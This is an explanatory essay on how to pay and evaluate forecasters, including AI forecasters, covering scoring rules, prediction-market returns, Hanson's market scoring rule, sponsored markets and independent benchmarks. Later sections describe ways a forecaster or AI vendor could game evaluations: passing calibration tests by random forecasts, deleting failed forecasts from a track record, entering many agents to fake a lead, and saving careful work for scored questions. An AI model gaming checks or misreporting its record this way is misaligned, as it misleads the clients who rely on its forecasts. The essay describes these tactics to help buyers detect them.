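(*f* − *m*)(*t* − *m*) = ½[(*m* − *t*)² − (*f* − *t*)²] + ½(*f* − *m*)².

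The square bracket is the forecaster's advantage over the market in expected Brier score. The last term, which is never negative, measures how much the forecast differs from the price. So a forecaster who beats the market's score always has a positive expected profit before costs, and one who does not can still profit by disagreeing strongly enough in the right direction. In the three-outcome example, the rule might buy 22 contracts on B and bet against A with 16 contracts and C with 6, for an expected profit of $7. Gu and colleagues prove that any essentially different rule will lose money in some case where the forecast beats the market.

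The test of the rule covered 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI forecasters, some of which were the same model with different instructions. Five scored significantly better than the market price, by 0.003 to 0.008 on the Brier scale, and made simulated returns of 26% to 39%. One version of GPT-5.5 scored slightly worse than the market but still returned 16.8%. The simulation assumes that every bet, however large, goes through at the quoted price. The five results also seem to conflict with the ForecastBench analysis described earlier, in which no forecaster demonstrably beat the price, although the questions and models were different.

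The researchers also gave Gemini 3 Pro $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. The account ended with $360.67, an 80% return after $26.31 in fees. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. One market, on the size of the US oil reserve, produced $45.65, or 28% of the profit. The model's forecast took into account that the official count would take place before the first shipments of an announced sale showed up in it. That is real forecasting skill, but 26 days and $200 cannot show whether the returns would last or hold up with larger bets. Gu and colleagues say they were only testing whether the rule could work under real trading conditions.

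### AI leaderboards that measure both

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that scores AI models on live Kalshi questions and simulates bets based on their forecasts. On 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025, GPT-5 had an average Brier score of 0.184, against 0.187 for the market price, a lead within the margin of error. Betting $1 on each contract according to GPT-5's forecasts returned an average of 94 cents, and no model broke even.

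The betting rule probably made matters worse. It staked $1 on every contract, however small the gap between the forecast and the price. If a contract costs 2 cents and a model's forecast is 3%, the rule stakes the whole dollar on a long shot, and buyers of long shots lose the most on Kalshi.

Models trading real money have done worse. In *Prediction Arena*, six models lost between 16.0% and 30.8% on Kalshi. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov note that losses on Polymarket averaged only 1.1%, which suggests the results depended heavily on the venue, the available markets and how the agents traded. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecasts the same and changed only which bets an agent made, how large they were and how it limited risk. Results improved materially, though the sample was small.

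People show a similar gap between forecasting and investing. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) asked teams to forecast financial returns and choose investments. It found no connection between teams' scores on the two tasks across all entries. The best forecasters built relatively inefficient portfolios on average, apparently because many teams treated the tasks separately.

A client who hires an AI forecaster because of its trading profits may therefore get a good trader whose probabilities are poor. A trader can also gain by misleading other people. In 2017 an outfit called Delphi Analytica published a poll in which the musician Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan, and her price on PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. The political scientist Michael McDonald suspected that the poll was fake. He thought the motive was more likely mischief than profit, but anyone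 who had bet against Stabenow beforehand could have made money from the drop.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A client might avoid markets and pay a bonus if the forecaster proves well calibrated. The forecaster in the earlier example who says 30% every morning would collect this bonus, but would at least have to know how often it rains in the town.

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster does not need to know even that. The forecaster needs only the record of past forecasts and outcomes, and a source of random numbers. One simple method is to find two neighbouring numbers, say 40% and 41%, such that events happened more than 40% of the time after a forecast of 40% and less than 41% of the time after a forecast of 41%. The forecaster then picks one of the two at random. Over time the calibration errors shrink, even if an opponent chooses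 the outcomes, as long as the opponent cannot see the random choice in advance.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, extended the result to a much wider class of tests, those whose results at any time depend only on the forecasts and outcomes up to then. If such a test reliably passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass it with high probability by choosing forecasts at random in the right way.

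A client can avoid much of this by comparing forecasters on the same questions. Suppose two-thirds of days in the town have a 10% chance of rain and the rest have a 70% chance. A forecaster who gives the right probability each day has an expected Brier score of 0.13, while the one who always says 30% has an expected score of 0.21. Both are perfectly calibrated, so a calibration bonus would pay them the same.

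AI vendors could easily advertise calibration alone. In Prophet Arena, Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller calibration error than the market price (0.041 against 0.069) but a worse Brier score (0.194 against 0.187).

### Questions that resolve late or never

A forecaster who will be paid in ten years has less reason to work hard today, but the delay alone does not make it profitable to lie. Lying can become profitable when the payment date depends on the answer. In an example from Sempere and Lawsen, people forecast whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook over competition within four years. One leading forecaster commented that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, while the question could resolve "no" only years later, when they probably would not care.

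If the forecaster believes that the chance is *q*, and a point received at the end is worth only a fraction *d* of a point received soon, the best report is

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*).

A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% and has a *d* of 0.6 should report 16%. If late points are worth nothing to them, they should report 100%.

Maresca explains that markets distort long-range forecasts in a different way, because traders have to tie up money until the question resolves. Suppose an event two years away has a 20% chance. If the price is 18 cents, a buyer of "yes" puts up 18 cents to gain 2 on average, a return of 11% over the two years. If the price is 22 cents, a buyer of "no" puts up 78 cents to gain 2 on average, or about 2.6%. A savings account that pays 4% a year beats the second trade but not the first. Traders will therefore correct the price when it is too low and leave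 it alone when it is too high, so unlikely events in the distant future tend to look likelier than they are. Kalshi has paid interest on open positions since October 2024, and Polymarket since September 2025, which reduces this bias. But both pay about as much as a savings account, which may not be enough to attract someone who could buy shares instead.

Payment by score can work for conditional questions, but not for causal ones. A client can agree to pay only if the condition comes true, and the forecaster should still report honestly, because the chance of the condition scales every possible payment by the same factor. But if that chance is 5%, the payment has to be 20 times as large to provide the same incentive.

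For questions that resolve very late or never, a client could pay forecasters for agreeing with something available sooner, such as the view of an expert panel next year. A forecaster then earns the most by predicting what the panel will say, even when they expect the panel to be wrong. For example, Alexander faults some forecasters for underestimating AI progress, and anyone paid to match them would have earned more by underestimating it too.

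## Buyers who pay for information, and how they can check it

Someone who wants a forecast can offer to pay anyone who improves it. In such a subsidised market, traders win money from the sponsor as well as from each other, so they don't need many badly informed opponents to make a profit. The economist Robin Hanson set out the usual design in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003).

### Hanson's scoring rule

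A program quotes a probability for an event, and anyone may change it. Someone who moves the probability from *p* to *r* receives

*b* × ln(*r* / *p*) if the event happens, and

*b* × ln((1 − *r*) / (1 − *p*)) if it does not,

where ln is the natural logarithm and *b* is a sum that the sponsor chooses. A negative result is a loss. Economists call this the logarithmic market scoring rule.

Suppose *b* is $100, the probability starts at 50%, and a trader moves it to 80%. The trader gains $47.00 if the event happens and loses $91.63 if it does not. If 80% is the right probability, the trader can expect

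0.8 × $47.00 − 0.2 × $91.63 = $19.27.

The trader would earn an average of $16.70 by stopping at 70% and $14.83 by going on to 90%, so they do best by moving the price to the probability they believe.

The trader can do all this by buying contracts. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, describe an equivalent version in which the program sells contracts that pay $1 and raises the price as people buy. If traders hold *y* "yes" contracts and *n* "no" contracts, the price of "yes" is

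e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)).

Moving the price from 50 to 80 cents takes about 139 contracts, which cost $91.63 together, or 66 cents each on average.

The sponsor's total cost depends only on the opening and closing prices, because each trader takes over where the last one stopped. The sponsor loses the most when the price ends at 100% for the outcome that happens. If the outcomes start level, that loss is *b* × ln 2, or $69.31, with two outcomes and *b* × ln *m* with *m* outcomes. If one trader moves the price from 50% to 65% and another takes it to 80%, they can expect about $14 and $5, the same $19 in total as one trader making the whole move. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, makes the general point that a group costs the sponsor no more than an individual.

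The payment rises with the information that traders supply. This table assumes that the market opens at 50%, *b* is $100, and traders move the price to the right probability:

| Right probability | Expected payment to traders |
|---|---|
| 50% | $0 |
| 60% | $2.01 |
| 70% | $8.23 |
| 80% | $19.27 |
| 90% | $36.81 |
| 100% | $69.31 |

None of this requires high trading volume, because one well-informed person can collect the whole payment. In the earlier example, an analyst who had spent $5,000 to learn that a 60-cent contract was worth 70 cents needed to buy 50,000 contracts from other people. A sponsor could cover that research with a *b* of about $231,000. The sponsor would expect to lose $5,000 if the price stayed at 70 cents, but could lose as much as $212,000. If an AI agent can do the same research for $5, all of these figures shrink by a factor of a thousand. The sponsor would then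 risk losing at most $212, which a small organisation could afford.

The rule also avoids paying people who know nothing, because they have no reason to change the price. But traders have to risk their own money ($91.63 in the example), which some good forecasters can't or won't do.

A sponsor needs to close the market before the answer is public. Otherwise the first person to hear the news moves the price from 80% to 0 or 100% and collects another $50 on average. The sponsor then always loses the full $69, and most of it pays someone for reading the news quickly.

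Choosing *b* is also difficult, because a small purchase swings the price if *b* is too small, and even a big purchase barely moves it if *b* is too large. Chen and Pennock describe a later version in which *b* grows as people trade, funded by what amounts to a transaction fee, but that makes the reward for information depend on trading volume again.

Traders are certain to be honest only if they trade once. Suppose a trader knows that the right probability is 80% but first moves the price from 50% down to 30%. If nobody reacts, the trader can move it back up to 80% and still expect $19, the same as for moving straight from 50% to 80%. If the first move persuades somebody else to push the price down to 20%, the trader expects another $30 at that person's expense. Until the trader corrects the price, the sponsor sees one that the trader knows is wrong.

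### Who puts up the money

Chen and Pennock point out that a market run only to produce forecasts can reasonably lose money, since the operator may be willing to pay for them. When they wrote, Microsoft, Yahoo and two specialist firms were using Hanson's rule. A company that runs such a market for its staff keeps the forecast to itself, which makes the cost easy to justify.

A published price is harder to fund because people can use it without paying, a problem rating agencies also faced when they charged investors. Ten hospitals might all want the same flu forecast, and each would rather another paid for it.

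Governments can pay for forecasts that anyone may read. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for two markets that Hanson worked on and describes in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2016). DAGGRE ran from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 300 users a month and 100 questions at a time on foreign events. It paid its users $3,000 a month, none of it for performance. The plan for its successor, SciCast, was about 1,000 questions on science and technology, 3,000 users a month and no pay.

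Public money can also produce forecasts that nobody uses. Kalshi opened in 2021 with weekly questions about Covid-19 cases and vaccinations, which averaged about $8,000 in trades. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, its traders gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000, which they did. According to Asterisk, no hospital system or disease agency seems to have adopted the forecasts. Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, also with little effect on institutions, according to its former chief technology officer. That person now runs FutureSearch and so has a competing product to sell, but is also admitting that the earlier work had less effect than its makers hoped.

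A buyer can avoid free riders by keeping the forecast private. *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (Vitali and Pinson, 2025) designs a market of this kind for wind and solar power. A company that has to sell tomorrow's electricity by noon today could collect forecasts from midnight until 10 a.m. and receive one combined forecast soon afterwards. It pays a sum fixed before anyone submits, so it can't save money by pretending that the forecast was useless. The operator divides the sum between the sellers according to their accuracy, both that day and over time. If the company paid for the improvement on its own forecast instead, it could exaggerate how good its own had been, and somebody would have to audit it. With a fixed sum, however, the sellers as a group earn no more if they all improve. The market still suits forecasters who have useful information but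 lack the money or the wish to trade.

### Buterin's "info finance"

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, has argued since 2024 that predicting elections is only the first use of prediction markets. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes his definition of info finance, a wider field in which someone starts from a fact they want to know and designs a market to get it from the participants. Bettors make predictions for others to read, and the market produces forecasts as a public good.

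People can read a public good without paying for it, so someone else pays. On Kalshi and Polymarket, losing bettors provide most of the money. By February 2026 this worried Vitalik Buterin, who had invested in Polymarket. The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to* (2026) reports his argument that the venues had settled on sports and short-term cryptocurrency bets, which are exciting but give society little information. Buterin saw nothing wrong with taking money from people with "dumb opinions", but he thought a venue that depends on that money will end up encouraging such opinions.

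According to the crypto news site MyToken, Buterin would rather see two other kinds of participant lose money. Info buyers run automated markets, such as Hanson's, at a loss to learn something. Hedgers accept a loss on average in return for less risk. Buterin suggests that an AI model on a person's own device could study their spending and choose contracts that pay out if their rent, food or transport becomes more expensive.

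Hedgers would be a healthier source of income than naive gamblers because they get protection against a loss for their money. But few businesses have wanted such contracts so far, as the Houston broker Greenlight found. Hedging can also distort a forecast. If tenants will pay 22 cents for a contract on rising rents that has a 20% chance of paying out, and sellers want 2 cents for taking on the risk, the price overstates the chance of a rise even though nobody has made a mistake.

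In September 2026 Buterin praised Trueo, a prediction market that had just moved to Ethereum, as ethical and "not corposlop", a term for products that put short-term revenue ahead of social value (The Block's *Onchain prediction market Trueo migrates to Ethereum* (2026)). Buterin has an interest in Ethereum's success, and his praise is a judgement about Trueo's character. It doesn't show that information buyers are paying for Trueo's forecasts.

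### Sponsored markets in 2026

Gensyn, which argues that venues profit from vague questions, has proposed three other ways for them to earn money. A venue could charge a small fee, fixed when the market opens and the same for every subject and user. It could charge for settling questions, with providers competing on price and speed. Or it could have the person who creates a market pay for the answer, with others adding money to the same pool.

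The first proposal would stop a venue from changing its fees during a dispute, but a fee on every trade would still earn more from questions about football than from questions about flu. Fees for settling questions would at least grow with the number of questions rather than the amount traded on each. The third proposal goes furthest, because people who want an answer can pay for it even if the question is dull. Gensyn adds that money committed to a market like Hanson's stays there until the end, whereas traders on Kalshi and Polymarket can withdraw their offers when news arrives.

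Gensyn's market, Delphi, follows only part of this plan. Gensyn's *Overview of LMSR Market Design for Delphi* (2025) explains that it uses Hanson's rule. Members of the public cover the limited loss in return for trading fees. But Particle News' *Gensyn Launches Delphi, an AI-Settled, Creator-Owned Information Market* reports that a market's creator receives 1.5% of its volume and Delphi another 0.5%. The creator would earn $150 on $10,000 of trading, whereas under Gensyn's proposal the creator would pay. Creators therefore have the same reason as Kalshi to prefer popular questions.

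Delphi is also small. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* reports that it recorded "millions" in volume on a test network from December 2025 and then opened with invited creators only. Delphi has since gone live on Gensyn's main network. In *Building Delphi*, Gensyn concedes that "a price nobody trades into is just a number" and expects AI agents to do much of the trading on obscure questions.

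The largest experiment with sponsors is probably Polymarket's. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Opens the Pipes* reports that anyone can now attach rewards to any Polymarket question. The rewards go to makers, who earn more for posting larger offers, keeping them close to the middle price and leaving them up longer (Telonex).

A market maker collects these rewards whether or not the price is accurate. The rewards may still improve a forecast, because larger offers let informed traders earn more. But if no informed trader takes part, the sponsor has paid without getting a better forecast. Under Hanson's rule, the sponsor pays nothing if nobody trades.

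The best-known sponsor, a user called SixCart, accidentally put about $70,000 into rewards in February 2026 on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return*. Other sponsors seem to have spent much less. At one point in April, Struct's *Markets with Rewards* listed 15 sponsors and $152 in rewards on a question about a ceasefire between the United States and Iran that had traded $49.2 million in a day. A tennis match in Monte Carlo had three sponsors and $2,404 in rewards. Polymarket itself spends far more on subjects that bring in fees, and that month it set aside more than $5 million to reward makers on sports and esports.

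### How a track record can mislead

Buyers can reward good forecasts only if they can recognise them, and most have to rely on the seller's record. Suppose a seller makes 100 forecasts of 70%, and 70 of the events happen. The average Brier score is 0.21. If the seller then quietly deletes 20 of the 30 forecasts that failed, the average improves to 0.14, though the seller is no better at forecasting. A careful reader might notice that 88% of the events forecast at 70% had happened, but most would see only the low score.

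A seller that publishes dated forecasts before the outcomes are known cannot rewrite them afterward. This also rules out tests on past questions, whose answers may be in the model's training data. The seller could still pick easy questions, so someone else needs to choose them. Even then, the seller could publish only its good results unless whoever chose the questions scores every answer.

Buyers can also correct a published score for easy questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use a standard formula that splits the Brier score into three parts:

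score = *o*(1 − *o*) + calibration error − resolution

where *o* is the share of events that happened. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. In the earlier example of the rainy town, neither forecaster has any calibration error. The one who can tell the 10% days from the 70% days scores better because of a resolution of 0.08, while the one who always says 30% has none.

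A seller might advertise a seemingly excellent score of 0.08 on events that happened only 5% of the time, but saying 5% every time would have scored 0.0475. Another seller who scored 0.15 on events that happened half the time did far better than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

### Independent scorers and their interests

Four public projects score AI forecasters on questions that the forecasters did not choose.

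| Scorer | Source of the questions | What it compares | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Prediction markets and public data | AI models with each other and with earlier human forecasts | Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit |
| FutureEval | Metaculus | Bots and professionals on the same questions | Metaculus, which pays prizes to bot makers |
| Prophet Arena | Live Kalshi markets | AI models with the market price, and simulated bets | University of Chicago researchers |
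| Foresight Arena | Busy Polymarket markets | AI agents with the market price | Two people at Devnull, a Dubai company |

The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus have both received grants from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Grants help with the free-rider problem, which arises because anyone can read a published ranking without paying. They also let the scorer avoid charging the companies it ranks, which would recreate the rating agencies' conflict of interest. Metaculus does still benefit from the attention that a close contest between people and machines attracts. Buyers comparing vendors might also want to know that FutureSearch's chief is a former technology officer of Metaculus.

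Buyers need to check which version of a test a vendor is quoting. In ForecastBench's early results, the best AI models scored 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast and 0.136 when they could not, according to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov. Buyers who want forecasts on subjects without a market should look at scores from models that could not see the crowd's forecast.

Prophet Arena and Foresight Arena take their questions from Kalshi and Polymarket, which depend on trading fees. Both companies gain if people believe an AI agent can win money there, and a Kalshi employee co-wrote the earlier study of how accurate forecasters can profit. This doesn't let a venue change a model's score, since the outcomes are mostly public, but it does affect which questions the models face. Foresight Arena picks questions with the highest trading volume in the past 24 hours or sustained price movement,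 so a good rank shows little about how well a model would forecast for a hospital.

Foresight Arena has the most elaborate protection against altered forecasts. An agent first publishes a hash, a code computed from its forecasts and a secret number. Nobody can read the forecasts from the hash, so rivals can't copy them. After the deadline the agent reveals both the forecasts and the number, and a program on a blockchain checks that they produce the same hash. Anyone can later recalculate the scores.

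A developer can still enter many agents, because anyone with an Ethereum address can join. Suppose a developer enters 100 agents that are exactly as accurate as the market but differ from its price by 15 points on a typical question. After 350 forecasts, luck alone gives each agent's lead over the market a standard deviation of about 0.008. If the agents' errors are independent, the best of the 100 will appear to beat the market by about 0.02, and 350 forecasts are supposed to be enough to detect a lead of that size. A buyer would have to know about the other 99 agents to see that the lead could be luck.

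A developer could also game the comparison with the market price, because the benchmark uses the price at the moment when forecasts are due. If the right price is 60 cents and the developer briefly pushes the market price to 70, an agent that forecasts 60% gains 0.01 on the market for that question. Using only busy markets makes this manipulation expensive.

Foresight Arena has not yet ranked real models. The leaderboard that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov published in April 2026 comes from a simulation that uses Claude, GPT and other model names as placeholders. They also plan to let people stake tokens on the project and copy agents, which would give them a financial interest in rankings that attract attention.

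FutureSearch has the most direct interest in the result because it scores its own product on its own benchmark. Its comparison with Claude Opus 5 may well be fair, but a result from an outside scorer would be stronger evidence.

### What a buyer's own test would cost

A buyer can also send the same questions to two vendors and score both. The statistics that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use imply a simple rule for how many it would take. Suppose one vendor always gives the right probability and the other is always *d* away from it. On questions with a chance near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about

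6.2 / *d*²

resolved questions. That is about 275 if the second vendor is off by 15 points, 620 if it is off by 10, and 2,500 if it is off by 5. Real vendors both make errors, so the true numbers are higher.

At FutureSearch's high-effort prices, sending 620 questions to two vendors would cost about $2,500 to $6,200. A hedge fund or a ministry could easily pay this, though they might wait months for the answers. A subscriber who pays $20 a month could not afford it, but several small buyers could pool their questions and share the results.

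Such a test has an advantage over public tournaments if the buyer mixes the test questions with its ordinary orders. The vendor can't tell which forecasts the buyer will score, so it can't save its most careful work for them.
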